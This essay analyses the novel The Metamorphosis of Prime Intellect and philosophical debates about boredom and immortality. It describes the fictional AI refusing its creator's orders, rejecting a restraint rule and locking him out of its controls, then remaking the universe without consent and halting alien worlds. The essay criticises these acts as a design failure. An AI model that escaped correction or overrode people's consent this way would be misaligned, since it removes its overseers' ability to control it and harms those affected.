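Before building Prime Intellect, the computer scientist Lawrence builds a series of smaller talking computers and gives them Asimov's Three Laws. At a public demonstration, a reporter asks one of them whom it would save if Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out. It says it would save the murderer because that rescue is more likely to succeed, though it would also consider the danger he posed to other people. Lawrence never taught it this answer. Unlike the robots at Asimov's Hyper Base, which ran towards any danger they saw, Lawrence's machines compare outcomes from the start.

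ChipTec, a chip manufacturer, then pays for a much larger machine with ten million processors. Prime Intellect becomes a television celebrity, appearing as a face on a monitor that Lawrence carries from studio to studio. During one appearance, a man in the audience stands up with a rifle. His first shot hits the monitor, and Lawrence gets away. Lawrence is ready to go back on stage because live appearances make better publicity, but Prime Intellect refuses to appear with him. When he threatens to order it to, it tells him that it cannot obey.

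The refusal seems sensible. Someone has just fired a rifle, and the networks can film Lawrence in his own console room, so he loses very little by staying away. But he understands the danger and has accepted it, and his acceptance makes no difference under the First Law. He is annoyed and rather pleased. He could use the Debugger, his program for inspecting and editing the machine's associations, to delete the link between live television and snipers, but he leaves the link in place because he is proud of the machine's first independent act.

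Later, Lawrence meets two military men who want a version of Prime Intellect that can kill. He concludes that they arranged the shooting to test the First Law and that the gunman never meant to hit him. If he is right, Prime Intellect protected him from a danger that did not exist. It could not have known this, and with a rifle in the room, a machine that weighed everything properly would probably have made the same choice.

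When Lawrence refuses to remove the Three Laws, ChipTec threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect in two months. To protect itself and Lawrence's job, Prime Intellect gives higher priority to a physics puzzle that might be commercially useful. Its chips communicate through the Correlation Effect, a fictional loophole in quantum mechanics that lets them send signals instantly over short distances. Lawrence shows it ChipTec's secret test data, and in less than a minute it has a new theory of physics and the power to move or alter matter anywhere. It tries this out on Lawrence's briefcase, which appears in the air above the table and crashes down because Prime Intellect has forgotten to hold it up. A few minutes later, it sends one of the military men back across the site without asking him.

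### One patient, then everybody

Lawrence sits down at the Debugger and tries to add three rules to the First Law:

1. The machine may not alter a person's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission.
2. It may not interpret the contents of a person's mind in order to understand or predict behaviour.
3. It may not use any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission.

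Prime Intellect accepts the first two and ranks a breach of either just below directly causing a death. It rejects the third because it conflicts with the First Law. By then it has found a hospital less than two kilometres away, where a woman is dying.

The third rule would have kept the machine's power within limits that people set. It would also have required Prime Intellect to ask permission before saving someone who was unconscious, so rejecting the rule is hard to fault in this one case. But once the machine may act on people's surroundings whenever a life is at stake, it is limited only by its abilities.

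Caroline Hubert is 106 and has cancer in every organ. For years her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has stolen her painkillers to trade for cocaine, so Caroline's chart records a high tolerance for drugs she has hardly been taking. Another nurse gives her morphine according to the chart, and the dose stops her heart. Prime Intellect knows almost no medicine, so it studies the healthy heart of AnneMarie, who is in the room, and squeezes Caroline's in the same rhythm. It traces the tube in Caroline's arm back to a syringe to identify the morphine molecule, then removes every such molecule from her body in three minutes. Caroline moans because her pain has returned, but the machine does not yet know about pain and goes on to remove her tumours.

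The machine needs more computing power to do more, so it copies its circuits into some discarded silicon and becomes about ten times as powerful. It then reads the hospital's medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline's remaining problem is old age, which will kill everyone else as well. Unlike a doctor, the machine can stop ageing, and because it may not allow harm through inaction, it has to do so for everybody.

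Prime Intellect applies the same reasoning to weapons. It replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, while keeping nuclear submarines supplied with heat and adjusting the buoyancy of ships whose cargo now weighs less. When Mitchell, one of the military men, pulls the trigger of a pistol aimed at Lawrence, the gun vanishes. The machine offers to return it if Mitchell promises not to use it, which Williamson's humanoids would never have done.

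While it treats Caroline, Prime Intellect also locks Lawrence out of his own controls. He can still view its associations through the Debugger but can no longer change them. Unlike Sledge, Lawrence never intended such a lock, and he thinks the machine added it because it feared what his changes might lead to. Earlier, before the machine began to spread, he could have tripped the circuit breakers in the basement. He thought this would probably work, but he could not bring himself to destroy what he had spent his life creating.

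### The Change

Williams explains in *Technical Background* that his plot required him to assume that the universe is a big computer. If so, a machine with enough control can rewrite what the computer holds. Prime Intellect does this in the Change, when it replaces the physical universe with Cyberspace, which stores only the properties of things that matter to humans. This takes far less room than tracking every particle, so the machine can attend to everyone all the time.

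The fan-written TV Tropes page on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes the machine as motivated to prevent anyone from coming to harm. Williams's blurb on the book's website similarly says that Lawrence had not realised "how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive". Ordinary physics, in which hearts stop and brakes fail, has become one of the dangers the machine can remove.

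Nobody agreed to the Change. The machine had accepted a rule against altering people without permission, but it ranked that rule below the one against causing death, and evidently below preventing death too. It made Caroline young again without asking, and after almost six centuries she still resents this. She lets her body age to about her late thirties, then has the machine return it to sixteen, partly to remind herself of the first time.

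### What people may do there

Prime Intellect grants any wish that does not affect someone else, without asking for a reason. If a wish affects other people, they can negotiate and agree to it. A person can have a planet to herself, live as an animal or give up her body. She can also set the physical rules of her own world, including how fast wounds heal, but she cannot make death permanent. The machine may not read her mind.

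The machine still puts safety above orders, but it can now undo injuries so easily that it rarely has to refuse an order. Suppose that if the swimmer from the earlier example drowns, she suffers five horrible minutes and is then back on the beach. Her expected loss per swim falls from about 21 minutes to 0.0003 seconds, so a rule that gave even a little weight to her wishes would let her go in. Lawrence tells Caroline that since the Change hardly anything affects the First Law.

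The machine can be lenient with criminals for the same reason. Soon after the Change, many people wanted it to punish or eliminate the serial killers and rapists of the old world. It refused, reasoning that they could no longer hurt anyone and that punishment would serve no purpose. It keeps real children away from these men but lets them live as they like with consenting adults. No government could protect the public that well without locking them up. Most inhabitants are content with this, and many worship the machine, which seems to embarrass it.

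Prime Intellect's repairs have failed once. Caroline deliberately infected herself with rabies, and the machine spent 56 hours discovering that it could not mend her nervous system and would have to go back and reassemble her instead. She did not exist during that time, so she is the only inhabitant of Cyberspace who has ever been dead there. Prime Intellect has not let anyone repeat the experiment. It tolerates injuries it knows it can undo, but it bans the cause of any it finds it cannot undo quickly enough, as firmly as a humanoid would.

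### The Death Contract

Prime Intellect is normally always listening, so anyone can get out of trouble with a word. This doesn't suit the Death Jockeys, who die for sport, so they have negotiated an exception called a Death Contract. Under it, the machine stops listening and keeps following the last order it received, which is to leave the person alone. Caroline asks for the standard terms and names a number of hours. She feels a buzz confirming that Prime Intellect has heard her, and then it stops listening.

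After that she cannot call it back. Williams allows the Contract to end in three ways:

- the owner of the world she is in countermands it;
- the agreed time runs out;
- she is about to die, at which point the First Law takes over and the machine restores her.

Anyone can make a Contract, but it is harder to escape than Sledge's immunity, which he could give up in a whisper. A woman under a Death Contract cannot end it by shouting, because she made it to overrule whatever she might say once the pain started.

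This should be a problem for a machine that has to obey people, because it cannot obey both her earlier order to stay away and her present order to come back. People usually follow the later order, since a woman who has learned what something feels like knows more than she did when she agreed to it. But if the later order always took priority, nobody could make a Death Contract.

### The fraction in the machine

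Prime Intellect settles the matter with a sum. For each of the Three Laws it calculates an Action Potential, which Lawrence can call up on an old television set and which Williams defines as a fraction:

**Action Potential = the harm done by acting ÷ the harm done by not acting**

"Harm" here means damage as the relevant law defines it, so under the Second Law it means disobedience. When the fraction is below one, acting would do less harm than doing nothing, so the machine must act.

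If Caroline is under a Contract and begs to be let out, Prime Intellect can either rescue her, which breaks her earlier order, or leave her there, which ignores her present one. If we score breaking the earlier order at 106 and ignoring the present one at 100, the fraction is 1.06, so Prime Intellect isn't obliged to intervene and leaves her there. (The scores are invented, but 1.06 is the novel's figure.) When she is about to die, the fraction under the First Law determines what it does. Saving her would do no harm and not saving her would let her die, so the fraction drops to zero for a moment and the machine brings her back.

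The novel gives three values for a Contract that the person wants to escape:

| Terms | Action Potential | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, at first | 1.12 | It need not intervene, so the Contract holds |
| No time limit, after AnneMarie's case | 0.99 | It must intervene, so the Contract is worthless |
| With a time limit | 1.06 | It need not intervene, so the Contract holds again |

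The fraction doesn't measure how much is at stake, since it is 1.06 whether the two sums are 106 and 100 or 106 million and 100 million. Lawrence once tricked the machine into displaying its potential for showing him the code it had rewritten during the Change. The answer was 1.065, and the quantities behind it were enormous, which meant the machine was very afraid to show him the code and only very slightly less afraid to refuse.

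Lawrence worries most about the fraction being close to one. Acting can change the quantities it compares, so the machine might start to act, find that the fraction had risen above one, stop, and find that it had fallen again. Asimov's Speedy ran in circles around a selenium pool for a similar reason. In Cyberspace, billions of copies of Prime Intellect work together, and only a copy higher in the hierarchy can restart one that gets stuck. Copies get stuck now and then, especially when the Death Jockeys are busy. The top copy, which answers to Lawrence and takes a special interest in Caroline, has no copy above it to restart it.

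Even so, the fraction improves on the rule at Hyper Base because its numerator includes the drawbacks of intervening. But someone still has to decide what belongs in the numerator and denominator and how much weight to give it, and Lawrence lost his chance to do so when the machine shut him out.

### AnneMarie's mind

After the Change, Caroline went looking for AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen her painkillers. Using a Contract with no time limit and a good deal of persuasion, she tricked AnneMarie into tormenting herself until AnneMarie lost her mind. Prime Intellect now permanently stimulates the pleasure centres of AnneMarie's brain directly, and she does nothing else.

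Lawrence's ban on probing minds should have made this impossible, because it prevents the machine from working out which neurons do what. But a person can work it out herself by telling the machine to stimulate one neuron at a time and noticing how each feels. The Second Law obliges the machine to comply, because each request is for a physical act on her own brain and affects nobody else. People in Cyberspace can therefore request the kind of operation that the humanoids imposed on people to make them permanently content.

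Prime Intellect can give AnneMarie a perfect body at any moment, and presumably did so during her torments. But her mind, like other minds in Cyberspace, kept the effects of everything that had happened to her. To mend it, the machine would have to interpret its contents and then change them without her permission, and Lawrence has a rule against each. She will never give permission, because she no longer talks to anyone. The machine did restore Caroline after the rabies, but Caroline was dead at the time, whereas AnneMarie's brain is working as she instructed.

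Lawrence had good reason for both rules, as Sledge's operation shows, but he could have added a narrow exception. People could have left instructions asking the machine to restore them to an earlier state if they stopped responding to the world for, say, a year. Prime Intellect already holds Caroline to her earlier orders for twelve hours at a time, so it already acts on the same principle.

Judged by pleasure alone, AnneMarie may have the best life in Cyberspace. She also has everything she now wants, though this is hardly the life she would have wanted when she was well. Anyone who counts friendship or knowledge as good will say that she has lost nearly all the good things in life.

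Prime Intellect considers AnneMarie human but has doubts, and if she is no longer human, then a person has in effect died in its care. Those doubts lowered the Contract's value from 1.12 to 0.99, since an open-ended Contract had led directly to her condition. They also cut the potential for undoing the Change from 37 to about 12. Once the Death Jockeys began setting time limits, the machine grew confident that a Contract would not produce another such case, or at least not so quickly, and the value rose to 1.06. The time limits were only a narrow repair. Lawrence has a Contract without one, because the machine puts him in a category of his own, and anyone who wants to find her own pleasure centres can do so without a Contract.

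### Who counts as human

The Three Laws require Prime Intellect to protect human beings, but it has never settled what a human being is. At first it could rely on obvious signs such as human DNA, a sufficiently complex brain and the use of language. Then people began to turn themselves into animals or do without bodies, and it did not want to stop protecting them. Lawrence thinks that it now judges by history, counting as human anyone who started out in a human body, became a mind that may take any form, and still has desires for the machine to satisfy. Caroline notices that this is circular, because the laws tell the machine to serve humans and it recognises humans as the ones it serves.

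The definition protects everyone who was born human, but no one else. Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens, probably without thinking much about the aliens. At the time of the Change, about four hundred other worlds had life, and their inhabitants far outnumbered humanity. Prime Intellect stopped these worlds and put them in storage. It regards them as a First Law threat because their inhabitants might one day learn to do to humans what it has done to them. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm", and has tried and failed to talk the machine out of it.

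The decision uses the same calculation as the ban on the swim. Stopping four hundred worlds harms no human being, so the numerator is zero. Leaving them running carries a tiny chance of a disaster for humanity, so the denominator is slightly more than zero. The fraction is therefore zero, and the machine must act. It would reach the same answer for four million worlds, or for a threat a thousand times less likely, because the rule counts only harm to humans and so doesn't protect anyone else.

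Lawrence insists that the aliens are inactive, not gone. Caroline asks how likely they are to become active again, and when he admits that they probably never will, she calls them dead. In the novel's terms, she was once dead herself for 56 hours, because she did not exist during that time, even though the machine could bring her back. The aliens have been in much the same state for nearly six hundred years, and the machine does not intend to bring them back.

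The line between humans and aliens has also become harder to defend. Lawrence tells Caroline that the aliens look more human as humans become stranger. A citizen of Cyberspace may have eight legs, or no body and no interest in company, and still get the machine's full attention because of her own DNA or an ancestor's. Prime Intellect has noticed this, and its confidence in the Change has been falling for centuries, but it has not restarted any world.

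### What Williams thinks went wrong

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, written at least eight years after the novel, Williams analyzes the flaws in Lawrence's design. He argues that the Three Laws fail to separate short-term goals for a particular job from the "supergoals" that define a machine's purpose and ethics. Prime Intellect has no underlying ethical system, and its working goals refer only to "immediate human desires". That might be good enough for a machine in a box that has to hold a convincing conversation, but Williams thinks it is nowhere near good enough for one with the powers of a god.

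Williams criticizes Lawrence harshly, who does not seem to have much of an ethical system either. Lawrence could have installed a better one under the design, and he let the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it. Williams also says that Lawrence's real failure was building something he could not correct afterwards.

The charge about immediate desires fits AnneMarie's case well. The machine did what she asked, one neuron at a time, and had no broader idea of her good that might have made it hesitate. The charge fits the aliens less well, since nobody asked Prime Intellect to stop their worlds and Lawrence begged it to restart them. The fault there is in whose interests the machine counts. Even if it had understood very well what is good for human beings, it would have put those worlds in storage if it had kept the same definition of "human".

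A larger purpose also has dangers, as the humanoids' commitment to happiness did. If Lawrence had given Prime Intellect a settled view of what makes a life good, it might have refused to stimulate AnneMarie's brain, but it might equally have refused Caroline her Contracts. It already dislikes the Death Jockeys, and it long ago tried to reform Caroline but gave up. A machine more certain of its ethics might have kept trying.

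Williams's complaint about correction is easier to accept because it does not depend on knowing the right ethics in advance. With access to the Debugger, Lawrence could have redefined "human" after he learned about the aliens, or added an exception for people in AnneMarie's state. He could also have made things worse, as could anyone who forced him at gunpoint to make changes, which Mitchell nearly did.

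## Boredom in an endless safe life

In the opening chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Caroline Hubert is 690 years old. She could have a planet of her own design, but her world is a bare floor under a blank white sky. A young man has spent two years designing a lethal cave and invites her to die in it. By the end of the first tunnel she is so bored that she finds a quick way to finish.

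Caroline might be bored because her life has no end, because nothing can hurt her for long, or because she would be hard to please anywhere. Her boredom therefore doesn't show that anyone would feel like this after six centuries of perfect safety.

### Kinds of boredom

Psychologists usually define boredom as the unpleasant experience of wanting to be engaged in something but being unable to. A passenger with a four-hour delay and a dead phone is probably bored, because he wants something to do. A man dozing in a deckchair is also doing nothing, but he isn't bored because he doesn't want to do anything else.

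*Immortality without boredom* (Bortolotti and Nagasawa, 2009) distinguishes situational boredom from habitual boredom. A passenger bored by a delay has the situational kind, which lifts when she boards. Habitual boredom stays with a person whatever she does. Anyone who lives forever will often be situationally bored, but so are people who live to eighty, and they don't usually wish they had died sooner. Boredom is therefore a reason against immortality only if living forever would make people habitually bored.

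Habitual boredom often accompanies depression, but a bored person still wants to be engaged in something, while a severely depressed person may have stopped wanting that. Boredom also differs from the judgement that one's life lacks meaning. In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman (2020) report an example from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who asks us to suppose that Mother Teresa found every moment of her work with the poor and sick utterly boring. Her life would still have mattered a good deal because she helped so many people. Conversely, a man may spend ten happy years absorbed in a computer game and then decide that none of it was worth doing.

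Caroline is bored by the cave, but not habitually bored. She defends her ranking among the Death Jockeys with fierce energy, which also makes depression unlikely. She keeps fit by real exercise and enjoys her friend Fred's grisly jokes. Her trouble is closer to the gamer's. The narrator calls her "a collector of useless skills and worthless experiences", and she leaves her hair tangled because nothing Prime Intellect fixed for her would be uniquely hers. Her ranking is all she has, although she won't admit it matters to her. She has found something to do but doesn't think it is worth much, and a more exciting cave would not change that.

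### The card counters

In his essay on the novel, Roger Williams argues that happiness is a state but life is a process. People enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them. Humans are like this because it makes them do what keeps them alive and continues the species, but the same drive is poorly suited to eternity or to a machine that grants every wish.

He had watched card counters in casinos reach a point where the game offered them nothing new. Card counters keep track of the cards already dealt in blackjack so that they can bet more when the odds favour them. Some had become so skilled that they could count without thinking, and they found the play joyless. He sat with people who could hardly contain their boredom while they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They knew from a spreadsheet at home that even spectacular losses were temporary dips in a rising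 total. He writes that winning the first million was an adventure and winning the second was a grind.

His argument has three premises:

1. People find lasting enjoyment only in activities that change them.
2. Each person has limited room to change in directions that interest her.
3. An endless life will eventually use up that room.

He concludes that immortals would need what he calls "un-growth", perhaps gradual forgetting or a periodic reset, so that they could grow again. He expects them to find any form of it unpleasant.

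The card counters are weaker evidence for the premise about change than they first appear. They had mastered blackjack, but they had also turned it into a job, learned to predict its long-run results and made a lot of money, and any of these could take the fun out of a game. Blackjack is also simple enough to master completely, as Roger Williams points out. People play chess with pleasure for fifty years without completely mastering it. Other pleasures hardly depend on lasting change. A hot bath leaves the bather much as she was, and she is happy to have another the next day.

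The card counters' boredom is even harder to blame on safety, because they were not safe. They could lose more in one bad evening than many people earn in a year. The rising line on the spreadsheet made the loss matter less, but they had still lost the money.

A brain of fixed size can hold only so many memories and skills, so if it never stops changing, it must eventually return to a condition it has been in before. But repetition is not boring to someone who does not remember the earlier occasion. People already lose a good deal of what they have learned through ordinary forgetting, and most of that loss is painless, as when someone forgets the plot of a thriller they read ten years ago.

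Exhaustion doesn't explain the unhappiness of the novel's characters very well either, since none of them has run out of things to learn. Roger Williams says they are unhappy because they can no longer grow in the directions that interest them. Lawrence can't fix the computer, the Change has forced Caroline off her course, and Fred, a serial killer from the old world, can't kill anybody. Each wants something specific that Prime Intellect prevents, and would have been frustrated in the first year.

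### Roast pigeons

In *Parerga and Paralipomena* (1851), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer imagined moving the human race to a land of plenty where everything grows by itself, pigeons fly about ready roasted, and every man finds his sweetheart at once and keeps her without difficulty. He predicted that some people would die of boredom or hang themselves. Others would fight and murder one another, and so cause themselves more suffering than nature causes them now.

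Schopenhauer's prediction rests on his theory of desire. He held that wanting something means lacking it, which is painful, and that getting it brings brief relief, then boredom unless a new want appears. He also thought that if life had any positive value in itself, nobody could be bored, because merely existing would satisfy us. This doesn't follow, because existence might be good without being enough, just as bread has value even though people tire of eating nothing else.

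Schopenhauer's land of plenty also satisfies very few wants. Its inhabitants have food and love, but they could still want to play the violin well or find out what the stars are made of. Schopenhauer himself thought that art could release people from wanting for a while, but the bored people he imagines have apparently not tried it.

Prime Intellect would undo the murders. It could leave the pigeons in the air and let people fight by agreement, and nobody would stay dead. This removes Schopenhauer's worst outcome but leaves the boredom he expected to cause it.

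The people in Schopenhauer's story are mortal, so if he is right, plenty and safety can make life unbearable well within seventy years. Aurora, in "With Folded Hands", is in tears long before that. Her case is different because the humanoids have banned most of what she enjoyed, while nobody in Schopenhauer's story has forbidden anything.

### Elina Makropulos

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a life could become unbearable because of its length, even if its difficulties remained. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her the same age for three hundred years. By the end her life is dull and empty. She refuses to take the elixir again and soon dies.

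As Pereira and Timmerman reconstruct it, the argument begins with two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as the desire for water, depend on being alive and give nobody a reason to go on living. Categorical desires do give a reason. A woman may want to live so that she can see her children grow up, finish her novel or win a political struggle. Given enough time, Bernard Williams argues, she will either satisfy each of these desires or lose interest in it. She then faces a dilemma:

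- If she develops no new categorical desires, she remains the same person but becomes unbearably bored.
- If she develops completely different ones, she may escape boredom, but her character has changed so much that she has no reason now to want that future.

An example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan strengthens the case for refusing a changed future. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more years, probably happy ones, but would also transform her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, lose touch with her closest friends and befriend people who now irritate her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Anyone who hesitates or refuses must think that additional happy years are not all that matters.

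Several philosophers deny that time must exhaust our categorical desires. John Martin Fischer separates self-exhausting pleasures, which people want once or only a few times, from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest may be self-exhausting, but a favourite song is repeatable as long as the listener does not play it all day. A reader who rereads her thousand favourite books in turn, one each month, will return to the same book after about 83 years. If her memory is no better than ours, she will have forgotten much of it. Christopher Belshaw relies on such forgetting in his reply, saying that a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* would bore him only if he remembered the other nineteen in some detail.

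Shelly Kagan doubts that spacing would be enough. He imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds that even unfamiliar ones no longer engage him in a fresh way. This is easier to believe about a man who goes to galleries for novelty than about friendship. Pereira and Timmerman report a reply by Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, who find it absurd that after some number of close relationships another would add nothing to a person's life. The defender of Bernard Williams also has to explain why each pleasure would fade to nothing when it might settle at a lower level.

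Roy Perrett accepts that forgetting might prevent boredom but finds the prospect nauseating. Someone who keeps losing track of her progress has either never reached her goal or has already reached it countless times, and he thinks neither adds value to her life. His objection has some force against a scientist who makes the same discovery every thousand years and each time believes she is the first. It has less force against someone who forgets *Hamlet* and rereads it, because she was never pursuing a goal. The objection also concerns meaning rather than boredom, since a reader who enjoys the play as if for the first time is not bored.

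Bortolotti and Nagasawa dispute the prediction of boredom itself, arguing that a realistic account of how boredom forms does not show that an immortal must suffer from it. Repetition can explain why someone is tired of a particular song, but a person who is tired of everything may have something else wrong with her. Elina, for example, has had to live under a series of names, and everyone she loved in her first century is dead. That could leave her life empty however many new things there were to do. In Cyberspace, by contrast, everybody lives on together.

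In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also reject the claim that immortality would necessarily be boring, and distinguish kinds of immortality and kinds of boredom. Elina can stop taking the elixir, while Caroline cannot make her death permanent however long she waits. If endless life turned out badly, Elina's kind would be much safer to try.

These replies refute the claim that an endless life would necessarily become boring, but they do not show that boredom would be rare. Most people might still become bored within a hundred thousand years, and nobody has evidence either way.

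Even if all her present desires did run out, she might still have reason to live into a very different future. McMahan's cure changes a person suddenly, whereas an immortal's projects would overlap. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares them to the threads in a rope. Marya Schechtman answers that a person can also lose her identity slowly, and people do dread some gradual changes, such as becoming an extremist. But David Benatar points out that the argument would also apply to children. A boy who wants to be a footballer may grow up to be a philosopher, with almost none of his old desires left, and he still had good reason to grow up. I would rather become someone unfamiliar than die at seven, and most seven-year-olds would presumably agree if they understood the choice.

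### Whether valuing needs a deadline

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler makes a case against immortality that does not depend on boredom. He argues that the way people value things depends on their having limited time. Choosing one project means giving up another, so they have to decide what matters most. Their lives also have stages, and an achievement at nine is different from the same achievement at sixty. Ideas such as illness, danger and loss also get much of their meaning from the fact that people die. He doubts that much of what we now call valuing would survive without this limit.

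Immortals would still run short of some things. A woman with unlimited years cannot attend two weddings on the same afternoon, and if she neglects a friend for a century, the friend may not want her back. People also don't always seem to need a sense of limited time to value something. A small child loves her dog before she knows that either of them will die. Pain is also bad for someone who cannot die, as AnneMarie's torments in Cyberspace show.

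Scheffler could reply that the child's love is part of a life already shaped by mortality, whether or not she knows it. Nobody has lived any other kind of life, so this reply is hard to refute, but it is also hard to be confident that immortals could not develop priorities of their own.

Late in the novel, Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again. Roger Williams explains that another day of life becomes worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. This seems to support Scheffler, but they have also lost the machine that did everything for them. Their days may matter more because they can die, or because they suddenly have a great deal to do.

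### Long lives and safe ones

Elina's elixir stops her ageing, but it would not save her from a runaway carriage. Suppose someone who never aged had a one-in-2,000 chance (an invented figure) of a fatal accident each year. She would live for 2,000 years on average, exposed throughout to the dangers of ordinary life. If Bernard Williams is right, she could still run out of desires, and the danger would not restore them.

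The humanoids protect Aurora from almost everything, but nothing in the story suggests that they have abolished death from old age. Her time is still scarce, so Scheffler's argument gives her no reason to worry. She is unhappy because of what the machines have taken from her.

Safety can also remove sources of meaning that endless life alone would not. Metz's bored Mother Teresa has a reason to go on because people need her. In a harm-proof world nobody is destitute or dying, so she would have to find other work from the start.

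### Alone with a shock button

Psychologists can study people in a safe room with nothing to do, though they can't test what a thousand years does to a person. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) asked students to sit alone for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or pens, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, about half of the 146 students rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of a nine-point scale. In another study, 15 people who spent the time thinking rated their enjoyment 3.2 on average, compared with 6.9 for 15 people who could read, listen to music or browse the web.

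In the best-known experiment, researchers gave students a mild electric shock and asked whether they would pay to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once. One man, whom the researchers left out of their averages, pressed it 190 times. The researchers concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they shocked themselves.

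Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) read the same data differently in *Is thinking really aversive?* Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button. The midpoint of the enjoyment scale meant "somewhat enjoyable", so an average score was little evidence that people disliked the experience. Even the people who said they would pay to avoid the shock had rated it only slightly unpleasant. When the 18 who pressed the button explained why, 14 mentioned curiosity and only 4 mentioned boredom.

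In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) point out that these people had already felt the shock, so there was little left to be curious about. They also doubt that people reliably know their own motives. But one participant wrote about wanting to see whether the second shock hurt as much as the first, which is an understandable thing to wonder in an empty room.

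In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the two explanations in four experiments with 254 people. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, then made it 30% stronger. In the first experiment, participants could choose a familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock, and 62 of 70 gave themselves at least one. Many chose the strong shocks too, although people who wanted only a distraction from thinking should have clearly preferred the weakest.

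In the second experiment, people could try every button beforehand to satisfy their curiosity, and the proportion who shocked themselves fell from 89% to 80%. Eder and colleagues report this drop as significant, but they appear to have treated the 89% as an exact figure in their test. In a direct comparison of the two groups, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

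The third experiment is more persuasive because it included a button that did nothing, which anyone who just wanted something to press could have used, and 88% of the participants still shocked themselves. In the fourth, giving people pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference. In both experiments, people pressed most often in the first few minutes. Boredom tends to build over time, so this pattern fits curiosity better. The number of shocks rose with reported boredom only in the first experiment.

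Boredom probably plays some part. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, the same people watched an hour-long documentary in one session and a single clip from it on repeat in another. They ate more sweets during the repeated clip, and in a separate experiment, participants gave themselves shocks more readily during it. This comparison isolates boredom better than leaving people in an empty room does, because every participant had a shock button in both sessions.

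This evidence also counts against blaming safety for boredom. Watching the documentary was as safe as watching the repeated clip, and reading at home was as safe as thinking, but the activities differed in how monotonous they were. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* similarly identifies a lack of information in what people see and hear as a key driver of the choices they make when bored. A harm-proof world doesn't have to lack information, and one with fourteen trillion inhabitants probably wouldn't.

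### The contented majority

Roger Williams writes in his essay that everyone in *Prime Intellect* is angry, but he lists only Lawrence, Caroline and Fred. The novel's first chapter suggests that the other people, none of whom gets a chapter, are not all angry. Most do not share Caroline's dislike of the machine, and some are still having children after more than five centuries. The young man with the cave grew up among Catholics who built an Earthlike world and seem to have stayed there.

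A plot needs somebody who wants something and can't have it. A harm-proof world contains few such people by design, so writers have to look for the exceptions. Čapek chose Elina for the stage, and Bernard Williams then took her as a guide to what would happen to any of us. The hero of a novel about the shock experiment would surely be the man who pressed the button 190 times, rather than one of the students who sat quietly planning their holidays.

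The fact that contented inhabitants don't complain does not prove that their lives are going well. They may have lowered their expectations, and those who chose pleasure stimulation can no longer say how they feel. But boredom is a feeling, and people who are bored generally know it. Prime Intellect is not allowed to read minds, so it would have to ask them. If only one inhabitant in a million were as discontented as Caroline, that would still be fourteen million people, and any of them might have been the subject of a good novel.

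## Consequence: games, real losses and belief

The young man's cave bores Caroline, but it also makes her angry, because nothing that happens there can cost her anything. She wants a stake, meaning something a person can actually lose and cannot get back by asking. A stake has to meet three conditions:

1. The loss can really happen.
2. The person cannot cancel it at will, either while it is happening or afterwards.
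3. It matters to her outside the game in which she risks it.

Two friends who play poker for matchsticks don't meet the third condition, because by the next morning neither will care who won them. If one of them bets her rent money, she has a stake, unless her friend always gives the money back when she asks or she has marked the cards so that she can't lose.

### Dying for a rating

The Death Jockeys rate one another by inventiveness, daring and many other qualities, and they compete in classes such as Pain, Adventure and Imagination. When four challengers approach Caroline, Prime Intellect lists their records. She picks Timothy Carroll, a 22-year-old with a rating of nine and 116 recorded deaths, 103 of them at exhibitions.

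Timothy has entered his cave in the Authentic class, which admits only deaths that could have happened before the Change. The cave contains an invisible diamond cutting wire and stalactites of something like glass. He protests that the wire is physically possible, but Caroline calls it science fiction.

She also has a more serious complaint. She tells him that before the Change she spent years dying in a nursing home, not knowing that a machine would give her a healthy body at the end. For her, that ignorance was part of death. Timothy says that he wanted an artistic balance and that it is "just a game". She answers that this is the problem, and leaves.

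By her standard, no exhibition can be Authentic. A Death Jockey can get the geology right, but everyone who takes part knows they will be back in time for the next party. Still, Timothy has a point. Calling something a game is a criticism only if the player wanted real consequences. People play chess for decades without betting on it, and he has been through his own cave 23 times.

The pain in these games is real. As Williams tells it, Caroline discovered soon after she began dying regularly that the Change had not abolished pain, and under a Death Contract she cannot stop it. But pain in a Death exhibition is more like a condition of entry than a stake. The aim is to die, so Caroline can't keep her body whole by playing well. She suffers whatever happens, then gets her body back with an ache that soon fades.

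Her rating is a better candidate for something she can lose. It would fall if she stopped working at it, because new contenders keep arriving. Prime Intellect cannot restore it, since it depends on what other people think of her, and she cares about it between exhibitions as well as during them. So the Death Jockeys do have a real stake, but it has little to do with the danger they act out, since competitive bakers risk their standing in the same way.

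### Fifty-six hours

Caroline's rabies infection was different, although she did not know it at the time. She chose the disease because it caused one of the most horrible deaths on record, and she made sure she could not end it early. Around the eleventh day, she felt real fear for the first time in years. Then she found herself healthy again, looking down at her own dead body.

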